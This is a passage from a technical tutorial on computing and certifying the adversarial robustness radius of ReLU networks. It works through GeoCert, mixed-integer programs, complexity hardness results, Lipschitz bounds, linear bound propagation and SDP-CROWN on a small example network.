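They write each ReLU as a choice between two sets of linear constraints: either its input is at most zero and its output is zero, or its input is at least zero and its output equals its input. For every unit they keep the alternative that holds at x0, which confines the search to the home region. (One formula in the paper pairs the outputs with the wrong alternatives, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) The remaining constraints are all linear, so minimising the L-infinity distance is a linear program.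 For L2, the constraints are the same but the objective is quadratic.

Any input that this search finds has a different label (or a tie), so its distance from x0 is at least rho. The distance can be greater than rho because a nearer such input may lie in another region. In the example, the home region of x0 is the top wedge, where the nearest boundary point is (0.75, 1.25), at a distance of 1.061. The point (1, 0.5) is closer, but it is in the right wedge. The search can also find nothing, even when the radius is finite. The input (-1, 0) has radius 2, but it lies in the left wedge, where the margin is 2 throughout, so its home region contains no other label.

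Such an upper bound can still be informative. On an MNIST network, Bastani and colleagues found label changes within an L-infinity distance of 20 grey levels for 7.15% of the test images, while the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues found them for only 1.32%. Both figures are lower bounds on the true share, since either search can miss a counterexample. Bastani and colleagues' linear program took about 1.5 seconds per image because the solver started with only the equality constraints and added an inequality when a solution violated it. Solving with all constraints from the start took more than two minutes.

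For x0, the home region gives a lower bound of 0.354 and an upper bound of 1.061 on rho. To narrow this range, we have to examine other regions.

### How the regions fit together

Jordan and colleagues' GeoCert algorithm starts in the linear region containing x0 and works outwards. The inputs with the same class as x0 form a union of convex, flat-sided pieces, one for each linear region that contains such inputs. Rho is the radius of the largest ball around x0 that fits inside this union.

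For an arbitrary union of such pieces, even describing the outer boundary can take too much computation. Jordan and colleagues construct k pieces in n dimensions, each with only two flat sides, whose union has a boundary made of roughly k^(n-1) convex parts. This cannot happen when the pieces form a polyhedral complex, meaning that any two pieces that touch meet along a complete face of both. Each facet (a flat side of dimension n-1) then either belongs to two pieces and is an internal wall, or belongs to one and is part of the outer boundary. The boundary therefore has no more parts than the pieces have facets in total.

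We can prove that ReLU networks have this structure by adding the units one at a time. A unit in the first layer switches along a single hyperplane, so its cuts through neighbouring regions line up. A unit in a deeper layer switches along a different hyperplane in each region, because its input has a different affine formula in each. But that input is continuous in x, so the formulas in two neighbouring regions agree on the wall between them, and the two cuts meet there.

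The decision boundary cuts the regions in the same way. In the example, it follows x1 + x2 = 2 in the top wedge and x1 = 1 in the right wedge. The two pieces meet at (1, 1) on the diagonal between the wedges, so the boundary has no gap or overlap there.

Except for special choices of the weights, crossing an internal wall switches exactly one unit, so the next region is easy to write down. Regions that meet only in a corner, such as the top and bottom wedges at the origin, need no separate treatment, because a ball that grows past the corner must also cross the walls next to it.

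### GeoCert step by step

GeoCert keeps a list of facets sorted by their distance from x0, which programmers call a priority queue.

1. Run the network on x0 and write down the inequalities of the home region and the affine formulas for the scores.
2. Compute the distance from x0 to each facet of the region, including any part of the decision boundary inside it, and put the facets in the queue.
3. Remove the nearest facet from the queue.
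4. If it is part of the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is rho.
5. Otherwise, switch the unit that belongs to this wall. If the region on the other side is new, add its facets to the queue with their distances. Return to step 3.

A quadratic program gives the distance from x0 to a facet by minimising the squared length of a perturbation v, subject to x0 + v satisfying the facet's equation and the region's other inequalities. The formula for the distance to the hyperplane containing the facet is quicker to compute but gives only a lower bound, since the nearest point of the hyperplane may lie outside the facet.

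The stopping rule works because any path from x0 out of the explored regions must cross a facet in the queue. Every point closer to x0 than the nearest queued facet therefore lies in an explored region, on x0's side of the decision boundary. So the smallest distance in the queue is a certified radius at every stage, and stopping the program early still gives a valid result. When the nearest facet is part of the decision boundary, the certified radius equals the distance to a boundary point and cannot be improved.

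The run on the example is short enough to follow in full. Each wall is named after the two wedges that it separates.

| Facet removed | Distance | Region opened | Facets added |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (start) | 0 | Top | Top-right wall 0.354, top-left wall 0.354, upper ray 1.061 |
| Top-right wall | 0.354 | Right | Bottom-right wall 0.5, vertical segment 1 |
| Top-left wall | 0.354 | Left | Bottom-left wall 0.5 |
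| Bottom-right wall | 0.5 | Bottom | Lower ray 1.803 |
| Bottom-left wall | 0.5 | none | none |
| Vertical segment | 1 | none | Stop: rho = 1 |

The bottom-right wall shows why the quadratic program is necessary. This wall runs from the origin to (1, -1) along the line x1 + x2 = 0. The line is only 0.354 from x0, but its nearest point to x0 is (-0.25, 0.25), which is on the top-left wall. The nearest point on the bottom-right wall is the origin, at a distance of 0.5.

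Restricting the inputs to x1 ≤ 0.9 excludes the vertical segment. The class does not change at the line x1 = 0.9, which is only an edge of the allowed set, so GeoCert never adds this line to the queue as part of the boundary. It then stops at the upper ray and returns 1.061, the radius found earlier for this restriction.

Any boundary facet in the queue also gives an upper bound on rho. In the example, this bound is 1.061 at the start and 1 once the right wedge is open. GeoCert can ignore everything farther away than the bound, so it never needs the exact distance to the lower ray. In a large network this avoids many quadratic programs, because a region can have as many facets as the network has hidden units, and most are usually beyond the bound. A quick calculation shows whether a unit's hyperplane meets a box around the remaining search area. If it does not, the unit cannot switch there.

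To get a good upper bound before the search begins, Jordan and colleagues run a fast attack from several random starting points near x0. They then bisect along the line from each misclassified input back to x0 until they are close to the point where the label changes.

### Using the margin to skip regions

With plain distances, GeoCert has to open every region that the ball of radius rho reaches, including regions where the margin is large and the decision boundary is far away. A bound on how fast the margins can fall avoids some of this work.

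Let g_j(y) be the margin over class j at a point y, and let L_j be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of that margin. The margin can't reach zero within a distance of g_j(y)/L_j from y. Jordan and colleagues therefore sort the facets by the smallest value that

||y - x0|| + min over j of g_j(y)/L_j

takes on the facet. This number is a lower bound on the length of any route from x0 through y to the decision boundary. On the boundary itself one margin is zero, so the value is just the distance from x0. If b is the nearest boundary point, every wall on the straight line from x0 to b has a value of at most rho. GeoCert therefore gets through those walls before it accepts a boundary facet that is farther away than b.

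In the example, L = 2 is a valid bound. The value at x0 is 1.5/2 = 0.75, which is the certified radius at the start of the search. On the top-right wall, the smallest value is 1, at (0.5, 0.5), where the distance is 0.5 and the margin of 1 adds 1/2 = 0.5. The upper ray has value 1.061. On the top-left wall, the margin is 2 everywhere, which raises the value from 0.354 to 1.354. GeoCert removes the top-right wall from the queue, opens the right wedge, finds the vertical segment with value 1, and stops. It opens two regions instead of four.

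Over 50 random MNIST images per setting, the same change had the following effect on the average number of regions:

| Task and hidden units | Sorted by distance | With the margin term |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits, 70 units | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Two digits, 40 units | 25.6 | 15.3 |
| Ten digits, 70 units | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| Ten digits, 40 units | 90.3 | 27.5 |

However, each facet takes more computation, because the minimum over j is not convex and GeoCert has to solve a separate problem for every rival class. The saving is largest where the plain search opens the most regions.

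### The same problem as a mixed-integer program

Another exact method is to write the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it with a general-purpose optimiser. Here those variables are the on-off states of the units. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses this approach, and Jordan and colleagues compare GeoCert with it.

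Let z be the number going into a unit and h its output, and suppose we know that z lies between l and u throughout the search area. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and h = z. If u is at most zero, it is always off and h = 0. Otherwise the unit is undecided and gets a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, with four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z - l·(1 - a).

When a = 1, the constraints force h = z and z ≥ 0. When a = 0, they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

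Over an L2 ball of radius r around x0, the input of a first-layer unit with weights v and bias a0 ranges from v·x0 + a0 - r·||v|| to v·x0 + a0 + r·||v||. In the example with r = 0.3, x1 + x2 stays between 0.076 and 0.924, and x1 - x2 stays between -0.924 and -0.076, so neither unit is undecided and the problem has no integer variables. With r = 1.061, the upper bound from the home region, x1 + x2 ranges from -1 to 2 and x1 - x2 from -2 to 1, so both units are undecided.

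The L2 norm can appear in the objective or in a constraint. To find rho directly, we minimise (x1)² + (x2 - 0.5)² subject to h1 + h2 ≥ 2, which means that class 2 scores at least as high as class 1. The objective is quadratic and all the constraints are linear. To check a single epsilon, we replace the objective with the quadratic constraint (x1)² + (x2 - 0.5)² ≤ epsilon². With the L-infinity norm, the objective and all the constraints would be linear.

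Solvers usually avoid trying all patterns by using branch and bound. They first let a1 and a2 take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easier to solve and can only lower the minimum, so the result is a lower bound on rho. In the example, the four constraints then allow h1 + h2 ≥ 2 wherever 3·x1 + x2 ≥ 2, and the nearest such point is 0.474 from x0.

The solver then fixes one unit in each of its two states:

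- With the second unit off, the nearest solution is the point on the upper ray at 1.061.
- With the second unit on, the lower bound is 0.883, so the solver also fixes the first unit. With both units on, the nearest solution is (1, 0.5), at a distance of 1. With the first unit off there is no solution, because h2 would have to reach 2 and cannot exceed 1.

The minimum is 1, as before. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so tight values of l and u are very important.

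### Bisection on epsilon

Many verifiers only check whether the network is robust for one given epsilon. Bisection repeats this check to find a radius. It keeps a lower value that the verifier has certified and an upper value at which a counterexample exists, and tests the midpoint. A proof raises the lower value, and a counterexample reduces the upper one.

In the example, with starting bounds of 0.354 and 1.061, the verifier would certify 0.707, 0.884 and 0.972 and then find a counterexample at 1.016. After these four queries, rho lies between 0.972 and 1.016. Each further query halves the gap, which is 0.0007 after ten queries. If a counterexample lies well inside the ball, its distance from x0 is a tighter upper bound than the epsilon tested. Without a starting interval, one can double epsilon until the verifier finds a counterexample.

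Queries with epsilon near rho tend to take the longest, because the margin there is close to zero and coarse bounds are too loose to decide them. If the verifier runs out of time at a midpoint, the search returns the current interval. Jordan and colleagues point out that mixed-integer solvers, as normally used, start over for each epsilon, while GeoCert continues from its earlier computation.

### What the experiments measured

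Jordan and colleagues tested the exact methods on 128 random MNIST images per setting, using two small networks that only distinguish the digits 1 and 7. One had three hidden layers with 10, 50 and 10 units, and the other had two hidden layers with 20 units each. They compared the results with Fast-Lip, a method by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) that uses a Lipschitz bound to compute a quick lower bound. The average L2 results were:

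| Network | Fast-Lip bound | Exact radius | Fast-Lip time | GeoCert time | Mixed-integer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 hidden units | 1.289 | 1.555 | 0.010 s | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 hidden units | 1.319 | 1.607 | 0.013 s | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

GeoCert and the mixed-integer solver gave the same average radius, as expected of two exact methods. The quick bound was 17% to 18% lower but took at least a few hundred times less computation. For an epsilon of 1.2, the quick bound might well be enough for most images, and the exact methods would be needed only for the rest.

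GeoCert took longer on the 40-unit network than on the 70-unit one because it had to open about five times as many regions. The number of hidden units is therefore a poor predictor of running time.

In L-infinity the average radii were 0.191 and 0.187, about an eighth of the L2 values. With 784 inputs, the L2 radius could be up to 28 times as large as the L-infinity radius, so converting between the norms would have given a loose bound. The L-infinity runs were faster, taking GeoCert 1.3 and 4.0 seconds and the mixed-integer solver less than a second.

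A harder test used a network with three hidden layers of 20 units and a limit of 300 seconds per image, which was too short for either exact method to finish. On the five randomly chosen images in the paper, the certified radii were:

| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | 1.782 | 1.319 | 1.501 | 1.975 | 1.871 |
| GeoCert | 2.251 | 1.356 | 1.620 | 2.499 | 2.402 |
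| Mixed-integer | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

GeoCert starts from the Fast-Lip bound, so it could not do worse, and it improved on that bound by 3% to 28%. The comparison with the mixed-integer solver is less fair because that solver only tested the values 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. It could not have returned 2.25 even if it could have proved that bound. A finer grid might have narrowed the gap, but each additional query would have used some of the 300 seconds.

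The exact radius also shows how much an attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest counterexample. Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a counterexample at the smallest possible distance. GeoCert's counterexamples were on average 31.6% closer, so the attack's average distance was about 46% too large. The size of this gap depends on how long the attack runs and how well it is tuned. Still, one might have expected a strong attack to come close to the true radius on such tiny networks and a two-digit task.

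All these run times date from 2019 and come from one set of implementations, so they are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how large a network a current solver can handle.

### Why a fast exact method is unlikely

Both exact methods can take exponential time in the worst case, and results from complexity theory suggest that no other exact method avoids this for all networks. Deciding whether a ball contains a counterexample is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. The complementary problem, proving that the ball contains no counterexample, is coNP-hard.

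Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved this for inputs from a cube, which is an L-infinity ball, in their work on the verifier Reluplex. Their proof needs only one hidden layer, but the network must have more outputs than inputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues proved that even approximating the radius is hard. Their proof uses the L1 norm and networks with a single output, but allows any number of layers.

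These results left open whether the problem might be easier for a simple network with an L2 ball. Wurm answers this indirectly by adding layers in front of a network. These layers map every point of an L2 ball into the L1 ball inside it and leave points already in the L1 ball unchanged. This turns a question about L1 robustness into one about the L2 robustness of a deeper network, so L2 cannot be easier in general.

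Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, give a direct proof of hardness that needs only one hidden layer and one output. The proof holds for every set of inputs that contains an open set, including any L2 ball of positive radius, so the hardness comes from the network rather than the shape of the ball.

They start from a problem about graphs. Each edge between two nodes i and j has a whole-number weight w_ij, which may be negative. Can we split the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight? They prove that this is NP-hard and then build a network with one input per node:

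phi(x) = sum over all edges of w_ij · (ReLU(x_i - x_j) + ReLU(x_j - x_i)).

The bracket equals |x_i - x_j|. If we set the inputs of one group to 1 and the others to 0, each edge between the groups contributes its weight and every other edge contributes nothing, so phi equals the total weight of the split. They also prove that if phi is positive anywhere, it is positive for some split.

In an example with three nodes, the weights are w_12 = 2, w_13 = -1 and w_23 = -3. Separating node 1 from the others gives 2 - 1 = 1, separating node 2 gives -1, and separating node 3 gives -4. Only the first split has a positive value, and phi(1, 0, 0) is 1. The number of possible splits grows from three with three nodes to more than 500 trillion with fifty.

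The step from this network to robustness relies on phi having no biases, so phi(t·x) = t·phi(x) for any positive t. If phi is positive somewhere, it is therefore also positive arbitrarily close to the origin, and shifting the input moves this behaviour to any chosen x0. Let the score of class 2 be phi(x - x0) and the score of class 1 be a small positive constant delta. At x0, class 2 has score 0 and class 1 has score delta, so the network predicts class 1.

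If no split has positive weight, phi never exceeds zero and class 1 wins everywhere. If some split has positive weight, that weight is at least 1, because the weights are whole numbers. The corresponding step has length at most √n, where n is the number of nodes, so rescaling it to length epsilon gives class 2 a score of at least epsilon/√n. With delta = epsilon/(2n), class 2 wins at that point. The network is therefore epsilon-robust at x0 exactly when no split has positive weight, so a fast robustness test would also solve the graph problem. Froese, Grillo and Skutella compare the output with a threshold that it equals at the centre, which would leave a tie at x0 that the constant delta removes.

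In the example with three nodes and epsilon = 1, delta is 1/6. Raising the first input by 1 gives class 2 a score of 1, so the network is not robust.

The same construction rules out a fast approximation. If no split is positive, rho is infinite, and otherwise it is at most epsilon. An algorithm that always approximated rho to within a factor of 1,000 would distinguish these two cases.

Computing the exact radius is not much harder in L2 than in L1 or L-infinity. Once the active units are fixed, finding the nearest counterexample is a convex quadratic program, which Jordan and colleagues note can be solved exactly in polynomial time. A list of the active units, which Wurm uses as a checkable proof of failure for L1 and L-infinity, therefore works in L2 too, at least if ties count as failures.

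### Few inputs or few layers

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much easier the problem becomes when the network has few inputs. A network with d inputs, k hidden layers and at most n units in each hidden layer has at most about n^(k·d) linear regions. An algorithm can list them all and solve one linear program in each, or one quadratic program if the input set is an L2 ball. For the example network, n and d are 2 and k is 1, so the formula gives 2² = 4, the actual number of wedges.

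This running time is polynomial in the network's width when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed. The exponent grows with d, and the paper proves that this growth is unavoidable for a fixed number of layers if the exponential time hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is the standard conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

The proof encodes another graph problem, whose nodes have k colours. The task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network has only k inputs, each of which selects a node of one colour. Each node has a number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum, which lets the network recognise an edge from the sum of two inputs. The largest possible output is k + k(k-1)/2 if such nodes exist and at least 1 less if they don't. A much faster algorithm for networks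 with few inputs would therefore find these groups of nodes faster than the conjecture allows. A related result in the paper covers networks with one hidden layer and no biases, so the scaling argument extends the lower bound to L2 balls.

The paper proves that when the number of layers is unlimited, deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard, even if the network has only one input.

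For image classifiers, the number of on-off patterns usually gives a tighter upper bound on the number of regions than n^(k·d), because d is so large. A network with 70 hidden units has 2^70 patterns, or about 10^21. Jordan and colleagues trained a network of this size to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and counted how many regions an L-infinity ball meets as it grows. At the average radius of 0.19 the ball met about 6 regions, and by the time it covered every valid image it met at most 73. They had trained this network with a penalty on large weights, which probably reduced the number of regions, and the counts for ten digits were higher. But the worst case in the theorems comes from networks built to have many regions, and the computation needed for a trained network depends on how many regions lie within rho of the input.

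## Proving a safe radius for a larger network

Neither exact method finished within 300 seconds on a network with 60 hidden units, and networks for colour photographs have tens of thousands of them. For those networks, the practical goal is a lower bound on the robustness radius. The methods below compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. The certified radius is the largest epsilon up to which this bound stays positive. The methods are incomplete verifiers, because a negative bound does not show whether the ball contains an adversarial example.

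On the example network at x0 = (0, 0.5), where the true radius is 1, these methods certify radii between 0.53 and 1. More computation usually gives a larger certified radius, but not always, because much depends on how the network was trained.

### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

Let m(x) be the margin over one rival class, and let L be its Lipschitz constant or any larger number. As in GeoCert's margin term, the margin cannot reach zero within a distance of m(x0)/L from x0, because

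m(x) ≥ m(x0) - L·||x - x0||.

This distance is therefore a certified radius. With several rivals, one computes it for each and keeps the smallest.

The layers give a value for L. When one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. A ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart, so its constant is 1. An affine layer Wx + b stretches distances by at most the spectral norm ||W||, the largest singular value of W. For a network with N layers, this gives

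L ≤ ||w|| · ||W_(N-1)|| · ... · ||W_1||,

where w is the predicted class's row of the last weight matrix minus the rival's row.

In the example, the first weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, -1). The rows are perpendicular and each has length √2, so the matrix stretches every vector by a factor of √2. The margin is 2 - h1 - h2, so w = (-1, -1), which also has length √2. The product of the two factors is 2, so the certified radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

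Some papers instead use the Lipschitz constant L of the whole logit vector. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), then divides the margin by L·√2, because the difference between two logits can change by up to √2 times the distance the vector moves. The logit vector of the example network also has constant 2, so this method certifies a radius of only 1.5/(2√2) = 0.53. The method allows for the second logit rising while the first falls, although the second is always zero in this network. Using the difference row w avoids this loss.

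The product of the layers' spectral norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most to the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer triples x1 and leaves x2 unchanged, and the second layer outputs only x2. The product is 3, but the combined function's Lipschitz constant is 1. Such a mismatch becomes more likely with each added layer.

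The example network has no mismatch. Its margin has gradient (-2, 0) in the right wedge, so 2 is the true Lipschitz constant, and no valid estimate of it can certify a radius above 0.75. The bound is still loose because it uses the steepest slope everywhere, while in the top wedge, where x0 lies, the margin falls by at most √2 per unit of distance.

### Sharper and more local constants

LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, reduces the mismatch between layers by bounding several layers together. It uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, and solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem explained later in this section. LipSDP cannot improve on the bound of 2 for the example network, because 2 is that network's true Lipschitz constant.

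Another option is to bound the slope only within the ball. If L is a valid bound on the ball of radius epsilon, the certified radius is the smaller of epsilon and m(x0)/L. It is capped at epsilon because the margin may fall faster outside the ball. For a smooth function, the Lipschitz constant on a set is the largest dual norm of its gradient there. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) extends this rule to functions with kinks, such as ReLU networks.

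Software can compute the wrong slope at a kink. The function 2x - ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1, but the library PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at x = 0 because it sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors can occur only for exceptional choices of the weights. They also compute the local constant exactly for L1 and L-infinity with a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no fast algorithm can even approximate the constant well in those two norms, and computing it exactly in L2 is NP-hard.

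Fast-Lip, the quick bound that Jordan and colleagues compared with GeoCert, avoids the search through activation patterns. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) first determine which units can switch within the ball. They then compute the largest absolute value each coordinate of the gradient can take, and use the norm of the vector of these values as L.

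In the example, neither unit can switch for epsilon below 0.354. For a larger epsilon both can, and the gradient may be (0, 0), (-1, -1), (-1, 1) or (-2, 0). The largest absolute values are 2 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, so Fast-Lip bounds the gradient norm by √5 ≈ 2.236 and certifies a radius of 1.5/2.236 ≈ 0.671. This is smaller than the radius from the plain product, because no single gradient has both of those values.

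We can make better use of local information here by bounding the margin's slope separately inside and outside the home region. On any straight path from x0, the first 0.354 stays in the top wedge, where the margin falls by at most √2 · 0.354 = 0.5. The remaining margin is at least 1, so even at the steepest slope of 2 it takes another 0.5 of distance to reach zero. The certified radius is therefore 0.354 + 0.5 = 0.854.

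### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

Linear bound propagation finds an affine function of the input that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. The minimum of an affine function over an L2 ball is its value at the centre minus epsilon times the length of its gradient.

Only the ReLUs stand in the way of an affine function. As in the mixed-integer program, let l and u be bounds on the number z going into a unit. A unit that cannot switch within the ball is already affine there. An undecided unit, also called unstable, has an output that satisfies

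αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z - l)/(u - l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). Together with the lines 0 and z, it encloses a triangle that contains the graph, so this is called the triangle relaxation.

The algorithm then works backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable unit's output with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. The result can only be smaller than the margin.
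3. Substitute the affine formula for the unit's input, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The bounds l and u on each unit's input come from the same procedure, which treats that input as the output of a smaller network. Weng and colleagues compute them layer by layer, starting from the first. Their method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. A later verifier, alpha-CROWN, adjusts α for each unit to raise the final bound.

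Take the example with epsilon = 0.75. The inputs of the two units are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2, which equal 0.5 and -0.5 at x0. Each can change by up to √2 · 0.75 = 1.061, so z1 lies between -0.561 and 1.561, and z2 between -1.561 and 0.561. Both units are unstable. Both have weight -1 in the margin, so only the upper lines matter:

h1 ≤ 0.736·(z1 + 0.561)
h2 ≤ 0.264·(z2 + 1.561)

Substituting them gives

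margin ≥ 1.175 - x1 - 0.471·x2.

At x0 the right-hand side is 0.939. Its gradient has length 1.106, so it falls by at most 0.75 · 1.106 = 0.829 within the ball. The margin is therefore at least 0.110 throughout the ball, which proves that a radius of 0.75 is safe. The true minimum margin in the ball is 0.439.

To find the largest certified radius, let s = √2·epsilon. The same calculation gives a lower bound of

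2 - s - ½·√(2s² + 0.5).

It reaches zero when s² - 8s + 7.75 = 0, whose smaller solution is s = 1.128, so the certified radius is 0.797.

The ranges must match the ball under test, because wider ranges produce higher upper lines and so weaker bounds. The first step of branch and bound in the previous section built its upper lines the same way but got only 0.474, because it computed the ranges for a radius of 1.061.

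Weng and colleagues compared these bounds on MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer, trained without a defence. The numbers are average L2 distances over 100 images, each with a random wrong label as the target. The linear program optimises over the triangles instead of fixing one line per unit in advance.

| Network | Norm product | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Linear program | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
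| 2 layers | 0.402 | 0.590 | 0.633 | 0.752 | 1.878 |
| 3 layers | 0.102 | 0.270 | 0.439 | 0.497 | 2.039 |

Adding a layer reduced the average radius certified by the norm product to a quarter of its value, while the radius certified by Fast-Lin fell by less than a third. Fast-Lin took under a second per image on both networks, and the linear program took 195 and 714 seconds. The attack distances are upper bounds on the safe radius, so the true averages lie between the certified values and the attack distances. For the three-layer network, the average attack distance is still about four times the radius certified by the linear program.

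### Semidefinite relaxation

Bound propagation treats each unit separately. In the example with epsilon = 0.75, it allows z1 = 1.561 and z2 = 0.561 at the same time. Each value occurs somewhere in the ball, but no single point gives both, because the first requires a step up and to the right and the second requires a step down and to the right.

A semidefinite relaxation accounts for how the units constrain one another. It splits each unit's input z into a positive part u, which is the unit's output, and a negative part v, so that z = u - v. Both parts are at least zero, and their product is zero. The L2 ball is also a quadratic condition, so the whole problem consists of linear and quadratic conditions.

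The relaxation replaces every square and product with a new variable and puts these variables in a matrix. It then requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. The resulting problem is convex. The true squares and products always satisfy the requirement, but some other values do too, so the minimum may be too low.

A solver for this problem also produces a proof of its bound, which in small cases a person can check. For the example network, let r be the distance from x0 to x, and let v = ReLU(-z1). Then for every x,

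margin = 1 - r² + ½·[(h1 - 1.5)² + (|z2| - 0.5)² + v² + v].

The terms inside the square brackets are never negative, so the margin is at least 1 - r². This is positive for every r below 1, so the certified radius is 1, which is the exact value. As a check, at (0.8, 0.5) we have r² = 0.64, h1 = 1.3 and z2 = 0.3. The formula gives 0.36 + ½·(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.4, which matches 2 - 2·0.8.

The relaxation is not exact in general, and it takes far more computation. A dense version for n units has an n × n matrix of unknowns, and solution times grow roughly as n³, so ten times as many units take about a thousand times as long. Chiu and colleagues regard existing solvers as impractical above about 10,000 neurons. On an MNIST network with 200 hidden units, the semidefinite method they used for comparison took 0.3 hours per image.

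### What a box around the ball loses

SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, brings part of this accuracy to bound propagation by addressing a weakness in how it handles L2 balls. Bound propagation computes its straight lines from a separate range for each unit, and these ranges together describe a box. The smallest box around an L2 ball of radius R in n dimensions has half-width R, so its corners are √n·R from the centre. The lines must hold at those corners even though no input in the ball reaches them.

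Consider one layer whose inputs form a vector z, and a weighted sum c·ReLU(z) of its outputs. Bound propagation produces a lower bound g·z + h, with slopes g and an offset h that are valid on the box. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and computes a new offset that only has to be valid on the ball. If the ball has centre a and radius R, then for any λ > 0 the offset

h = -½·[λ·(R² - ||a||²) + ||φ||²/λ], with φ_i = min(c_i - g_i - λ·a_i, g_i + λ·a_i, 0),

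is valid. Chiu and colleagues derive the formula from a semidefinite relaxation, but it also has a short direct proof. Everywhere in the ball, ||z - a||² - R² is at most zero. Adding λ/2 times this quantity to c·ReLU(z) - g·z can therefore only lower it. The new expression is a sum of separate terms, one for each coordinate, so we can minimise each term on its own over all real numbers.

Each z_i equals t or -t for some t ≥ 0. If z_i = t, the part of the term that depends on t is (c_i - g_i - λ·a_i)·t + λt²/2. If z_i = -t, it is (g_i + λ·a_i)·t + λt²/2. Over t ≥ 0, the minimum of b·t + λt²/2 is -b²/(2λ) if b is negative and 0 otherwise. The smaller of the two minima is -φ_i²/(2λ), and summing this over all coordinates gives the formula.

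The number λ sets the penalty on squared distance from the centre. Increasing λ moves the minimum closer to the centre but also makes the term λR² larger. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust λ by gradient ascent without risking a false certificate. SDP-CROWN has one such parameter per layer, whereas an ordinary semidefinite relaxation has about n² unknowns for a layer of n units.

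### The case centred at zero

If a = 0, then φ no longer depends on λ, and the offset is -½·(λR² + ||φ||²/λ). The best choice is λ = ||φ||/R, which gives

h = -R·||φ||.

No larger offset is valid, because c·ReLU(z) - g·z equals -R·||φ|| at a point z on the edge of the ball. Each coordinate z_i of this point has absolute value R·|φ_i|/||φ|| and the sign that attains the minimum in φ_i.

With the slopes from bound propagation, the offset for the box is -R times the L1 norm of φ. The new offset uses the L2 norm instead, so with these slopes it improves on the box offset by a factor of at most √n. Chiu and colleagues write "at least" √n at one point, but their proof gives "at most".

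At the input (0, 0) of the example network, z1 and z2 are both zero and the margin is 2. A ball of radius epsilon around this input becomes a disc of radius √2·epsilon in the (z1, z2) plane. Bound propagation gives both units a slope of -½ and a combined offset of -1.414·epsilon. Using the disc changes the offset to -epsilon. The sloping part of the bound can fall by another epsilon within the ball, so the margin is at least 2 - 2·epsilon instead of 2 - 2.414·epsilon. This raises the certified radius from 0.828 to 1, which is the exact value.

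At x0 the centre of the disc is (0.5, -0.5). For epsilon = 0.75, keeping the slopes from bound propagation and setting λ to 0.471 raises the lower bound on the margin from 0.110 to 0.257. The certified radius becomes 0.889. The formula holds for any slopes, and Chiu and colleagues note that a verifier can optimise them as well. With g = (0, 0) and λ = 1, the formula gives the same bound as the semidefinite relaxation, 1 - epsilon², and a certified radius of 1.

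In deeper networks, SDP-CROWN also has to enclose the inputs of each later layer in a ball. The simplest way is to multiply epsilon by the spectral norms of the layers so far, but this has the same weakness as the norm product. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, -0.5) turns the unit disc into an ellipse with half-axes of 1.62 and 0.62, which the method would enclose in a disc of radius 1.62. The example network avoids this looseness because its first layer stretches all directions equally. Chiu and colleagues describe an extension that uses ellipsoids instead of balls.

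### An upper bound from the gradient

An attack shows how much room a certificate leaves. Following the gradient from x0 leads to the same boundary point as the search of the home region, at a distance of 1.061. Together with the certificates, this brackets the true radius of 1:

| Method | Bound on the radius at x0 |
|---|---|
| Margin / Lipschitz product, whole logit vector | at least 0.53 |
| Fast-Lip | at least 0.671 |
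| Margin / Lipschitz product, difference row | at least 0.75 |
| Linear bound propagation | at least 0.797 |
| SDP-CROWN, slopes from bound propagation | at least 0.889 |
| Semidefinite relaxation, or SDP-CROWN with free slopes | at least 1 |
| Attack along the gradient | at most 1.061 |

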